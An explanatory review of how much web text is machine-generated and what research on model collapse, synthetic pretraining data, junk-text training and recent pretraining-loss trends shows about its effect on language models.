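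Graphite's survey guards best against a fault peculiar to Pangram, because two other detectors, Copyleaks and GPTZero, showed a similar trend. Its earlier study, which used a single detector, gave shares only 3.3 percentage points higher on average. But Graphite has a commercial interest. Search Engine Journal describes it as an SEO firm, which means it helps clients rank higher in search results, and those clients have to decide whether to publish machine-generated articles. Graphite has released the detectors' classifications but not the pages' addresses, so outsiders can't check whether its sample of articles is typical.

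### Slop and training data

None of these surveys measures how much of the web is slop, because their detectors don't judge quality.

The newspaper audit comes closest to measuring slop, but only for one kind of fault. The researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written for hallucinations, such as invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. They found at least one in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Since 5.2% of all the articles were AI-generated, about 2.1% were both AI-generated and contained a hallucination. With only 100 AI-generated articles checked, the true figure could plausibly be between 1.7% and 2.7%. This estimate also leaves out articles that are accurate but padded or irrelevant, so the share of slop in these newspapers could be considerably higher.

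The surveys don't measure how much machine-generated text ends up in training data either, because corpus builders discard most crawled pages. Suppose 24% of the pages in a crawl are machine-generated. If a filter keeps 10% of human-written pages and 20% of machine-generated ones, the machine-generated share of the filtered corpus is 39%. If those rates are swapped, the share is 14%. To find the share in a particular corpus, a builder has to run a detector on the documents that remain after filtering.

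## What repeated training on model output does in theory and in small experiments

New models learn from some of the machine-generated text on the web, and their output then adds to it. If each generation copies the mistakes of the last one and makes a few more, the result could be model collapse, but researchers disagree about what counts as collapse and whether it will happen outside a laboratory. Much of the disagreement appears even in an example simple enough to work out by hand.

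### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Suppose some real measurements follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The "model" is another bell curve, and training it means setting its mean and variance to those of 100 samples. The first model learns from 100 real measurements, and every later model learns only from 100 samples that the previous model generated.

A variance calculated from 100 samples is right on average, but it's typically about 14% too high or too low, and these errors multiply from round to round. If the variance falls by 14% in one round and rises by 14% in the next, it ends at 0.86 × 1.14 = 0.9804 of its starting value. Equal rises and falls therefore shrink the variance by about 2% every two rounds. After 100 rounds the typical variance is 0.9804^50, or roughly 37%, of the original. After 1,000 rounds it is less than a ten-thousandth of the original.

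Repeated training reduces the frequency of rare values most. About one real measurement in 740 is above 3. If the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value and the mean is still 0, only about one generated value in 2.5 million is above 3.

The mean drifts randomly rather than shrinking. The first model's mean has an expected squared error of 1/100, and each later round adds a random error of the same expected size. After 100 rounds the expected squared error is 1, so an error as large as the original standard deviation would not be unusual.

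Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that with any fixed number of samples per round, the fitted curve's variance goes to zero with probability 1 and its expected distance from the real data grows without limit.

The growing distance is an average over all possible runs. But *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis from the Technical University of Munich, shows that the fitted curve stabilizes in almost every run. Once the variance is tiny, the samples are nearly identical and the mean stops moving. The average distance keeps growing only because a dwindling number of runs move further and further away.

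*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) makes a similar point about the variance. With 100 samples a round and a known mean, its formula gives an expected squared error of about 6.2 after 100 rounds. In a typical run, the variance falls from 1 to 0.37, a squared error of only 0.4. The typical run, which loses most of its variety in this example, is a better guide for the web because the web will go through this process once.

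### Keeping the earlier data

Now suppose that nobody throws anything away, so each model learns from the real measurements and everything generated since. To follow the mean alone, keep the variance fixed at 1. In round *k* the newest batch makes up only 1/*k* of the pool, so its random error moves the mean by only 1/*k* as much. Squaring gives

expected squared error = (1/100) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²)

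The sum in the second bracket never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table compares this with other ways of choosing the training data, scaled so that the first model's expected squared error is 1.

| Training data in round *k* | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 samples from the last model | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 × *k* samples from the last model | 1 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
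| Everything so far, real and generated | 1 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| 100 × *k* real samples | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Keeping all the data from earlier rounds works well at preventing a steady decline, even though only 1% of the pool is real by round 100. But 10,000 real samples would have given an error about 160 times smaller. The 9,900 generated samples increased the error, since a model trained on only the 100 real ones would have had a lower error of 1.

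In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues proved the 1.64 limit for linear regression, which estimates how an output changes in proportion to its inputs. Ott showed that keeping all the data also stops the variance of a bell curve from vanishing when that variance is unknown.

Developers could also discard the old data and generate a larger dataset each round. Xu and colleagues show that the error stays bounded if the number of samples grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds. If the number doubles every round, the total error is never more than twice the first model's, but the tenth generated dataset has to be 1,024 times the size of the real one. Fitting methods with a substantial bias need even faster growth.

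A model trained on generated samples can also, by luck, be better than the model that generated them. In the bell-curve example, the second model's mean is closer to the true mean than the first model's about 35% of the time. Generating 1,000 samples instead of 100 raises this to 45%, but no number of samples raises it above 50%. Telling whether a particular model improved requires real data to check it against.

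### The OPT-125M experiment

Shumailov and colleagues posted their work as a preprint in 2023, and *Nature* published it in July 2024. They distinguish early collapse, when a model starts to lose information about rare cases, from late collapse, when its output hardly resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

They attribute collapse to three kinds of error. First, a finite sample can miss things. If 2% of pages cover a topic, 100 random pages leave it out 13% of the time, and a model that learns only from those pages can't pass the topic on. Second, a model can be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to measurements with two peaks. Third, the training procedure can be biased toward certain results. The earlier bell-curve example has only the first kind, sampling error.

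For their language experiment, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta had pretrained, on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 dataset. This lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. The model then read each 64-token passage in the training set and wrote the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. The researchers fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the cycle, with five runs in all.

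When the later training sets contained no original articles, the models still learned some of the task but got worse. The paper describes the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise *of* 20 to 28 points or a rise *from* 20 to 28. *Position*, a critique of research on collapse by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), describes a chart in the preprint where perplexity levels off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. A rise from 20 to 28, or 40%, fits that range, but the first model's perplexity was reported as 34, not 20.

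The models degraded only slightly when the researchers mixed a fresh random 10% of the original data into every generation's training set. These models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real data.

Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations lost variety, producing more text to which the first model assigned a high probability. They also made new errors, producing some text that the first model would almost never have generated. The researchers penalised repetition to test whether repeated phrases were the cause, but perplexity then doubled.

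The models generated text using beam search, keeping the five most probable continuations at each step and discarding the others. This probably made the deterioration worse. Beam search consistently favours predictable wording, so the errors don't cancel out as random ones would. The experiment used a pretrained model fine-tuned on a small dataset, so it can't show how far a model pretrained from scratch on a mixed web crawl would deteriorate.

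### Letting the text accumulate

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments had the wrong set-up, because old web text remains available when a new model comes out. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new set of stories as large as the original. In one version of the experiment, the new stories replaced the existing training data, and in the other they were added to it.

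The error on held-out stories rose for every model size when each new set of stories replaced the last, but stayed the same or fell when the sets accumulated. An accumulating dataset also grows, which alone could help, so the researchers tried replacing the stories with a larger set from the latest model each time. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which is consistent with the bell-curve table.

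TinyStories is an odd stand-in for human writing because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated it. That doesn't invalidate the comparison between replacing and accumulating data, but stories at a kindergarten reading level contain few unusual facts or styles for a model to lose.

In an experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues with pictures of faces, accumulating the images slowed the decline of an image generator but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. They also cite another team's experiment, with a different image model and a much smaller dataset, in which performance fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

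### How a small share can limit the gains from more data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask whether extra data keeps helping when part of it is synthetic. Their basic case is linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. With plenty of data,

test error ≈ noise × *d* / *n* + *p*² × *c*²

Here *d* is the number of quantities the model has to learn, *n* is the number of examples, *p* is the share of the data that is synthetic, and *c*² measures how much the synthetic data differ from the real data. Adding examples shrinks the first term but does not change the second.

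If 1% of the examples follow a wrong relationship, the best fit to the whole mixture lies about 1% of the way from the right relationship to the wrong one. Squaring that distance gives the second term, 0.01² × *c*².

Suppose the noise and *c*² are both 1 and the model has to learn 100 quantities. With a synthetic share of 1%, the error is about 0.0002 at a million examples and 0.0001 at 100 million. With only real data, the same increase would cut the error from 0.0001 to 0.000001. At a synthetic share of 10%, extra data begins to lose its value at around 10,000 examples.

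This is the collapse that the paper reports with as little as 1% synthetic data. It is alarming for someone who plans to keep adding data, but the lowest reachable error is still 10,000 times smaller than with synthetic data alone.

The result holds only if the synthetic share stays the same as the dataset grows and the mismatch between synthetic and real data doesn't shrink. But a generator trained on more real data should produce more accurate examples, which would reduce the mismatch. Giving synthetic examples less weight helps only if that weight falls towards zero as the dataset grows, which amounts to discarding them.

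Dohmatob and colleagues found a plateau in small neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Their test on a language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, provides weaker evidence. A moderate share of synthetic stories slowed the improvement from extra data, but the researchers only expected a plateau to follow. The "real" stories were also machine-generated, by the model Mixtral.

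They also trained models of three sizes on synthetic stories alone. The larger models did better than the smaller ones when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens, but worse when trained on more than about 30 billion. Using a larger model therefore doesn't reliably protect against bad data, and with enough of it, a larger model may learn the generator's mistakes more thoroughly.

The two teams' results are compatible, because they ask different questions under different assumptions.

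| | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Dohmatob and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the error keep growing from one model to the next? | Does more data keep reducing the error? |
| Synthetic share | Rises towards 100% | Stays fixed |
| Source of the synthetic data | Earlier models in a series that began with real data | Any source with a lasting mismatch |
| Result | The error stays bounded | The error stops falling |

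In the bell-curve table, when all the data is in the pool, the error never exceeds 1.64 times the first model's, but the thousands of added samples don't reduce it.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse in early 2025 and found eight definitions of the term. Some papers didn't define it, and others switched between several definitions without notice. The table lists each definition and whether Schaeffer and colleagues judged the linear-regression example to meet it.

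| Definition of collapse | If new data replace old | If data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| The error on real data rises catastrophically | Yes | No |
| The error rises at all, compared with using real data | Yes | Yes |
| The error grows without limit | Yes | No |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | No | No |
| Extra data reduces the error at a different rate | Yes | Yes |
| Distinct groups in the data vanish or merge | No | No |
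| Rare cases vanish | No | No |
| The model produces things unlike any real data | No | No |

The rows about variety and rare cases are less reassuring than they look. The regression example cannot lose variety because it adds the same amount of random noise in every round. The refitted bell curve loses both variety and rare values when new samples replace old ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe two teams who interpreted one chart in opposite ways. In 2023 Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained a generator of face images with synthetic images added. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because their definition included any rise in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same chart that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the Gerstgrasser paper,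 so the critique isn't neutral, but its account of the misunderstanding is convincing.

The critique finds the same problem within the work of Shumailov and colleagues. Their OPT-125M models collapsed if the word means producing text unlike any real data, but not if it means error that grows without limit, because their error levelled off. In the bell-curve proof, the expected distance grows because the mean wanders, although the paper had defined collapse as losing rare cases and resemblance to the original.

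Schaeffer and colleagues make their own mistake here. Their formula shows the variance's contribution to that distance going to zero, but it doesn't, because a curve that has lost all its variance will always have the wrong variance. The contribution does stay bounded, so they are right that the mean makes the expected distance grow.

### How realistic the catastrophic scenarios are

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the worst predictions depend on conditions that developers will never create. They expect computing power and the amount and quality of data to keep rising, and synthetic text to accumulate alongside real text while real text's share of the total falls.

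Completely replacing human text with model output is clearly unrealistic. Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that the leading labs have already collected large amounts of text from before chatbots. These archives protect older knowledge better than new knowledge. An archive from 2021 contains nothing about a kettle that went on sale in 2026, and if most pages about that kettle are machine-generated, a model has little human text about it to learn from.

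Even if the archive keeps growing, a developer with a limited budget might train on only a sample of it. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error appears to stabilise in experiments of this kind, but nobody had proved that it must. They expect data quality to rise partly because of better filters, so their expectation can't be evidence that poor text needs no filtering.

They also argue that if random sampling is the only source of error, the number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset. By that reasoning, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. Similarly, the variance of the bell curve falls to 37% of its starting value after about as many rounds as there are samples in each round.

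But sampling error can't explain the OPT-125M results. WikiText-2 has about 2 million tokens, or roughly 33,000 passages of 64 tokens, so by the same reasoning a serious decline should have taken thousands of rounds, but the models deteriorated within nine. This probably happened because the text they generated systematically overrepresented probable wording, a bias that a larger dataset doesn't correct. Similarly, when Gerstgrasser and colleagues lowered the temperature, which makes a model choose likely words more often, the error rose faster when new stories replaced old ones.

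### The loss of rare cases

Keeping old data can also fail to prevent a loss of diversity if models systematically overproduce typical outputs. Suppose that every model generates data with a standard deviation 10% smaller than that of its training data, and that the datasets are so large that sampling error is negligible. If each dataset replaces the last, the standard deviation falls to 39% of the original after nine rounds of generation. If all the data accumulate in equal batches, the standard deviation of the combined data falls to 83% of the original by the tenth batch and 67% by the hundredth, and it keeps falling as more batches are added.

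New human data would stop the decline. If half of every new batch came from people, the standard deviation would settle at about 92% of the original. A half-and-half mixture is plausible, since Graphite estimated that about half of new English articles are machine-generated. However, real text has no single standard deviation, and nobody knows whether 10% is a realistic amount of narrowing.

Schaeffer and colleagues predict that when models are trained on a mixture of accumulating real and synthetic data, average error won't rise catastrophically, but some rare data will disappear at an unknown rate. They expect this to harm minority groups disproportionately. Shumailov and colleagues likewise point out that low-probability events often concern marginalised groups and also matter for understanding complex systems.

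Average error is a poor way to detect the loss of rare cases. If 1% of a test set is in a little-used dialect, and a model's average loss on that 1% doubles from 3 to 6 while the rest stays at 3, the overall average rises only from 3.00 to 3.03. The language experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues relied mainly on this kind of average, so they give good evidence against a general breakdown but very little about rare cases. As of early 2025, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody had worked out how keeping old data affects anything other than average error. That is a big gap, because the loss of rare cases is the most plausible harm.

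### Many models learning from one another

The web contains text from many models, so each new model may learn from its competitors as well as its own predecessors. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second learns from the first. A source is stable if it never changes, as with human data or an old model that nobody retrains.

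A group of models provably collapses if no stable source supplies it with training data, directly or through other models. Any model that learns from that group, even indirectly, also collapses. A model can therefore collapse even if most of its data is human-written, and a model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its teachers learned only from stable sources.

Whether a group of models collapses can depend on whether one model learns from another. In one example, model A never changes, model B learns only from A, and three others learn from A, B and one another. None of the five collapses. If A starts learning from B, then A and B form a closed loop with no outside source, and all five models collapse, including one that also learns from human data.

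Here collapse means that, as the number of rounds increases, a model's error grows without bound relative to what it would have been with the same amount of real data. The proof also assumes that datasets grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so it doesn't answer the question Dohmatob and colleagues asked about ever larger datasets. Any model trained on a web crawl gets some human text directly, so closed loops seem unlikely among general-purpose models. They are easier to imagine among specialised models trained only on each other's output.

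Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, use a more abstract set-up. A generator sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid sentences, while an adversary can mix the generator's own past output into the examples. This replayed output does no harm if some fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee success for every language, but it can make some otherwise solvable tasks impossible if the number needed may depend on the language. The generator can succeed while producing only a narrow range of valid sentences, so even the favourable result doesn't guarantee that rare cases are preserved.

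Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether differences between models reduce knowledge collapse. They divided WikiText-2 articles among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and fine-tuned each copy on its own portion. The copies then generated text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round. The total amount of data was the same regardless of the number of copies.

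A single model did best only over the first two or three rounds. Over ten rounds, using four models gave the lowest average perplexity. When the models had 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, the single model deteriorated more and the best number of models rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original articles in each round helped the single model most, but using several models still worked better in the long run, by a smaller margin.

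Hodel and West suggest that a model can learn more from another model's output than from its own. They acknowledge that their results also have a less interesting possible explanation. With 16 models, each one trains on only a sixteenth of the text, so it has less bad data to learn from. Follow-up tests in the paper indicate that this doesn't fully explain the results. Still, all the models started as copies of the same pretrained model and differed only in which random slice of Wikipedia they trained on. Commercial models differ in more ways, but they also learn from much of the same web, so it isn't clear whether they would correct one another's errors or share them.

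## What happens when language models are pretrained on machine-generated text

Machine-generated text in a pretraining corpus can make a new model better or worse, depending on the text. For someone building a corpus, this is a more immediate concern than what happens after ten generations of models. Text that developers have a model write specifically to train another model can help. That may not hold for machine-generated pages that a crawler finds, because their owners wanted to attract shoppers or search traffic. Experiments on poor text written by people give some idea of how low quality alone affects a model.

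### Text generated for training

The largest public comparison comes from Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The ordinary web text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced three kinds of synthetic text:

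- rewrites of crawled pages as clear, well-organized prose in the style of Wikipedia
- rewrites of crawled pages as questions and answers
- new textbook chapters, about 450 tokens long, based on keywords from the crawl

Each kind made up a third, two-thirds or all of a training set, and ordinary web text made up the rest. The researchers then measured each model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, on other English text from 15 sources, including Wikipedia articles. A higher loss means the model predicts such text less well. Models with a higher loss usually have weaker abilities overall, but the loss doesn't show which abilities are weaker.

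| Training text | Loss compared with ordinary web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | About the same, but worse for larger models |
| Two-thirds rewritten pages | Lower |
| One-third rewritten pages | Lower, and slightly better than two-thirds for larger models |
| Textbook chapters only | Clearly higher |
| Two-thirds textbook chapters | Higher |
| One-third textbook chapters | Lower once the training set exceeds about 20 billion tokens |

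With one-third rewritten pages, models trained on large datasets reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with web text alone. Kang and colleagues describe the effect of more data with the formula

loss = *B* / *D*^β + *E*

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The researchers fitted *B*, β and *E* to their results. If β were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the first term. A tenfold speed-up would then be worth as much as halving the part of the loss that extra data can remove.

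The rewritten pages probably did better because each one keeps the subject and most of the facts of an existing page, whereas a textbook chapter generated from a keyword contains only what the Mistral model learned about that keyword in training. A website owner who gives a model a list of kettles and publishes the output is doing something closer to generating chapters from keywords, so the good results for rewritten pages may not apply to that kind of website.

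#### Why this doesn't contradict the 1% result

Dohmatob and colleagues found that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop extra data from helping, whereas Kang and colleagues' models improved when a third of the training data was synthetic. The main difference is what counts as real data. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory compares synthetic data with real data from the same source as the test data. Kang and colleagues compared it with a raw web crawl and tested the models on other collections, so synthetic text could give better results by being more useful for those collections than the crawl was.

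Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the advantage, because the crawl's word frequencies were closer to the test text's than those of any of the synthetic data. Rewriting, which the paper likens to aggressive filtering, may help by removing clutter. If so, the gain would probably be smaller over web text that had already passed a good quality filter.

Kang and colleagues say that the results for textbook chapters fit the predictions of model collapse, but this seems only partly right. In Dohmatob's theory, the harm from synthetic data becomes more visible as the dataset grows, because real data would have kept reducing the error. But the textbook chapters did the most harm in small datasets, and the mixture with one-third chapters went from worse than ordinary web text to better as the datasets grew. A simpler explanation is that the chapters covered too narrow a range of subjects and styles,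 which matters most when a model is trained on little else.

#### How much to add, and who should write it

In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of rewritten pages came out at around 30%. The shares listed for that search jump from 20% to 50%, so the 30% figure must come from interpolation or from the main runs that used one-third rewritten pages. For textbook chapters, the best share was often below 5% with small models and datasets, and it rose with scale.

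Stronger models didn't necessarily produce better training text. The researchers had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the results. The 8-billion model's pages were more useful than the 3-billion model's, but the 70-billion model brought no further gain, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were consistently worse than the 8-billion model's. These runs used only 5 billion tokens, so the ranking could change in longer training. Still, the results suggest that slop won't necessarily become better training data as chatbots become better writers.

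The paper projects its curves to 8 trillion tokens and, separately, to models with 400 billion parameters, far beyond anything the researchers trained. By one projection, even a model trained only on textbook chapters would eventually reach a lower loss than one trained only on the crawl. The model trained on chapters did clearly worse in the actual runs, so that projection is hard to believe without a much larger experiment.

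The synthetic text also had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the crawl, and words that were common in the test data but rare in the training data raised the loss. Kang and colleagues didn't test whether the models knew fewer obscure facts, which may not show up in an average loss. They trained on synthetic data for only one round, so their results don't rule out rare cases slowly disappearing over several generations.

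In studies that use benchmark scores instead of loss, the model that writes the training text may have memorized benchmark questions and could pass them on to the new model. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked rewritten web pages for any ten-word sequence that also occurs in a benchmark. In the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents (0.057%) had one. Copied questions therefore can't explain much of a gain in scores, though the check would miss questions that the model had reworded.

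### Machine-generated pages found on the web

Successive web crawls provide a rough natural experiment, because recent ones contain more machine-generated text. Hugging Face's 2024 blog post *FineWeb* compares the 96 crawls behind FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens. After basic filtering and removing near-duplicates, the team took two random samples of 27 billion tokens from each crawl. It trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on each sample and tested all 192 models on the same benchmarks.

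Hugging Face also counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often used, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. The models trained on the latest crawls nevertheless did well on the benchmarks. The team concluded that the synthetic text didn't seem to do drastic harm and might even have helped, but that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

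That conclusion is suitably cautious, because crawls differ in many other ways that could hide a real effect of machine-generated text. Models trained on some crawls did far worse than those trained on others, and the team couldn't find out why, though it checked for changes in the most common web addresses and for benchmark questions leaking into the crawls.

The latest crawls in the comparison also contained much less machine-generated text than today's. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated imply that about 10% of English-only pages were machine-generated in early 2024, compared with 33% in August 2026. If a tenth of the tokens were machine-generated and taught the models nothing, each model would have had 24.3 billion useful tokens instead of 27 billion. With a β of 0.3, the part of the loss that data can reduce would be about 3% higher. The comparison could have revealed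 text that actively damages a model, but a difference this small would have been almost impossible to notice.

A more direct test would divide the pages of one recent crawl into machine-generated and human-written text and train otherwise identical models on each part. Detector errors would make the two parts somewhat less distinct. With Open Pangram's error rates on English-only pages and a machine-generated share of 33%, about 89% of the flagged pages and 12% of the unflagged pages would be machine-generated. The researcher would also have to match the two parts by subject and type of website, because otherwise the experiment might mostly compare, for example, shop pages with university pages.

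Basic filtering doesn't keep all nonsense out of a corpus. The tool Nepenthes traps crawlers in a maze of pages filled with random, vaguely grammatical text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for 36 of these pages in the parts of FineWeb that came from two crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one. FineWeb's language filter had classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. A single page can't affect a model, but fluent slop would presumably get through such filters much more often than Nepenthes text.

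### Low-quality text written by people

Slop is usually both machine-generated and low-quality, so it helps to know how low-quality human writing affects a model. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four existing chatbots further on Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023. They used continual pretraining, in which a model that has finished its original training goes back to predicting the next token. They then gave each model brief instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests.

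The study defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Under the second, junk posts had superficial subjects, such as conspiracy theories, or attention-seeking language, such as "WOW" and "TODAY ONLY". GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts into junk and good ones by this second definition, and its labels matched those of human labellers on 76% of posts.

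The next table gives the results for one of the chatbots, Llama 3 8B Instruct. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, which the model had to answer after reasoning step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Share of junk | ARC, short popular junk | RULER, short popular junk | ARC, superficial junk | RULER, superficial junk |
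|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% (control posts only) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

When junk was defined as short, popular posts, training on junk alone did a lot of damage, but a mixture with 20% junk made little difference. Under the second definition, which is much closer to slop, the harm nearly disappeared once a fifth of the posts were good. A pretraining corpus is always a mixture, so the mixture results in the middle rows are more relevant to it than the all-junk results in the bottom row, which are the paper's headline figures.

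#### What the lower scores mean

The ARC score may have fallen because training on thousands of very short posts made the model answer more briefly, and not necessarily because it lost scientific knowledge. After training on short, popular junk, the model gave 84% of its wrong answers without reasoning first. When it was supposed to reason, its ARC score was 14.9 points lower with junk than with control posts, but the difference was only 4.6 points when it had to answer without reasoning.

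Xing and colleagues tested the two parts of the first definition separately. Popularity alone lowered the ARC score by 16.6 points, and length alone lowered it by 10.0. On RULER, length had the larger effect, lowering the score by 16.9 points compared with 13.7 for popularity. Popularity is therefore the better indicator of the damage only for reasoning, although the paper's abstract makes the claim without that limit. The effect of popularity is still surprising, and an ordinary quality filter wouldn't measure popularity.

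Training on short, popular junk also made the model less safe. Its risk of complying with harmful instructions, measured on a benchmark called AdvBench, was 88.8, compared with 68.0 after training on control posts. With superficial junk the risk was 84.4, compared with 83.8 for the good posts, so the quality of the posts hardly mattered. Both figures are well above the original model's 61.4, which suggests that further training on tweets of any kind can weaken a chatbot's safeguards. Scores on personality questions moved erratically, so it's hard to draw any conclusion from them. For psychopathy, the model scored 46.1 after training on superficial junk alone but 9.3 when a fifth of the posts were good.

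#### Attempts at repair

The researchers then tried to undo the damage from the short, popular posts. When the model criticized and revised its own answers, it made even more mistakes. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model. That supports the idea that part of the problem was a habit, but GPT-4o-mini may also have supplied some of the missing reasoning.

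More training only partly repaired the models. The researchers increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, and the larger set had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried training on up to 2.4 million tokens of cleaner web text. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points worse than the original on ARC-Challenge, 9 points worse on RULER and 17.4 points worse on AdvBench.

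Some of that gap isn't due to junk, because the model trained on control posts had also lost 5.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 4.2 on RULER. To isolate the lasting effect of junk, the researchers would have had to put the control model through the same repair.

The experiment also differs greatly from ordinary pretraining. The models were trained on only about 1.2 million tokens of posts, at the end of training and with nothing else mixed in. A pretraining corpus contains trillions of tokens, with the poor ones scattered among the rest. The results are a good reason not to update a finished chatbot on unfiltered social media posts, but they are much weaker evidence about pretraining on a corpus in which a tenth of the pages are padded product guides.

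### The argument from continued progress

Language models have become much more capable since 2023, even as machine-generated text spread across the web, so training on recent web text probably hasn't ruined them.

Benchmark scores aren't a good test of how machine-generated text affects pretraining, because much of a model's ability comes from later training stages. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among open-weight models with equally good pretraining, as measured by perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (interval 35% to 75%). A developer could therefore use slightly worse pretraining data and still release a better assistant.

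Pretraining loss avoids this problem because developers measure it before the later stages. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 of them for METR, which evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14% a year. The pretraining loss of Anthropic's models has also been falling, according to a chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which the company's chief science officer published in December.

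The timing of pretraining progress doesn't fit a simple story of collapse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Machine-generated text was spreading across the web during those years, so the slow progress could be read as a sign of collapse. But the loss then began to fall much faster, while the machine-generated share of the web was also growing faster than before.

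The exact shape of OpenAI's curve is uncertain. Mowshowitz mentions that the test set is small, and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss per token even if the model is no better. He thinks the acceleration is probably not a measurement artefact. In any case, falling losses at two leading companies are hard to reconcile with a general breakdown of the kind seen when each model trains only on the previous model's output.

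This is strong evidence against a catastrophe so far, but not evidence that unfiltered web text is harmless. Leading developers filter crawled text before training on it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) notes that the developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 used classifiers to select educational pages. OpenAI's curve comes from models trained on data the company chose, and the published loss figures don't show how much machine-generated web text that data contained. Good filtering could have produced the same curve even if the discarded pages would have done serious harm.

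OpenAI also measured the loss on code from its own codebase, but loss on code is a poor guide to how well a model predicts other text. Compared with a Hugging Face model trained on FineWeb, one trained only on FineWeb's educational pages had a lower perplexity on programming code (7.0 against 7.7) but a much higher one on Reddit posts (29.9 against 23.8). A model could get better at predicting OpenAI's code while getting worse at predicting text in dialect, local news or pages about kettles. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the amount of code in the training mix as an example of what developers adjust to improve pretraining. Adding code would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's code regardless of how the web pages affected the model. If models wrote some of the code in the test set, part of the improvement could also come from learning to predict text by other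 models.

Finally, the curve combines the effects of everything that changed from one model to the next. At 0.156 a year, the loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026. The curve would look the same if better methods and more computing power had lowered the loss by 0.17 and machine-generated pages had raised it by 0.05. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to train a second model in the same way without those pages.

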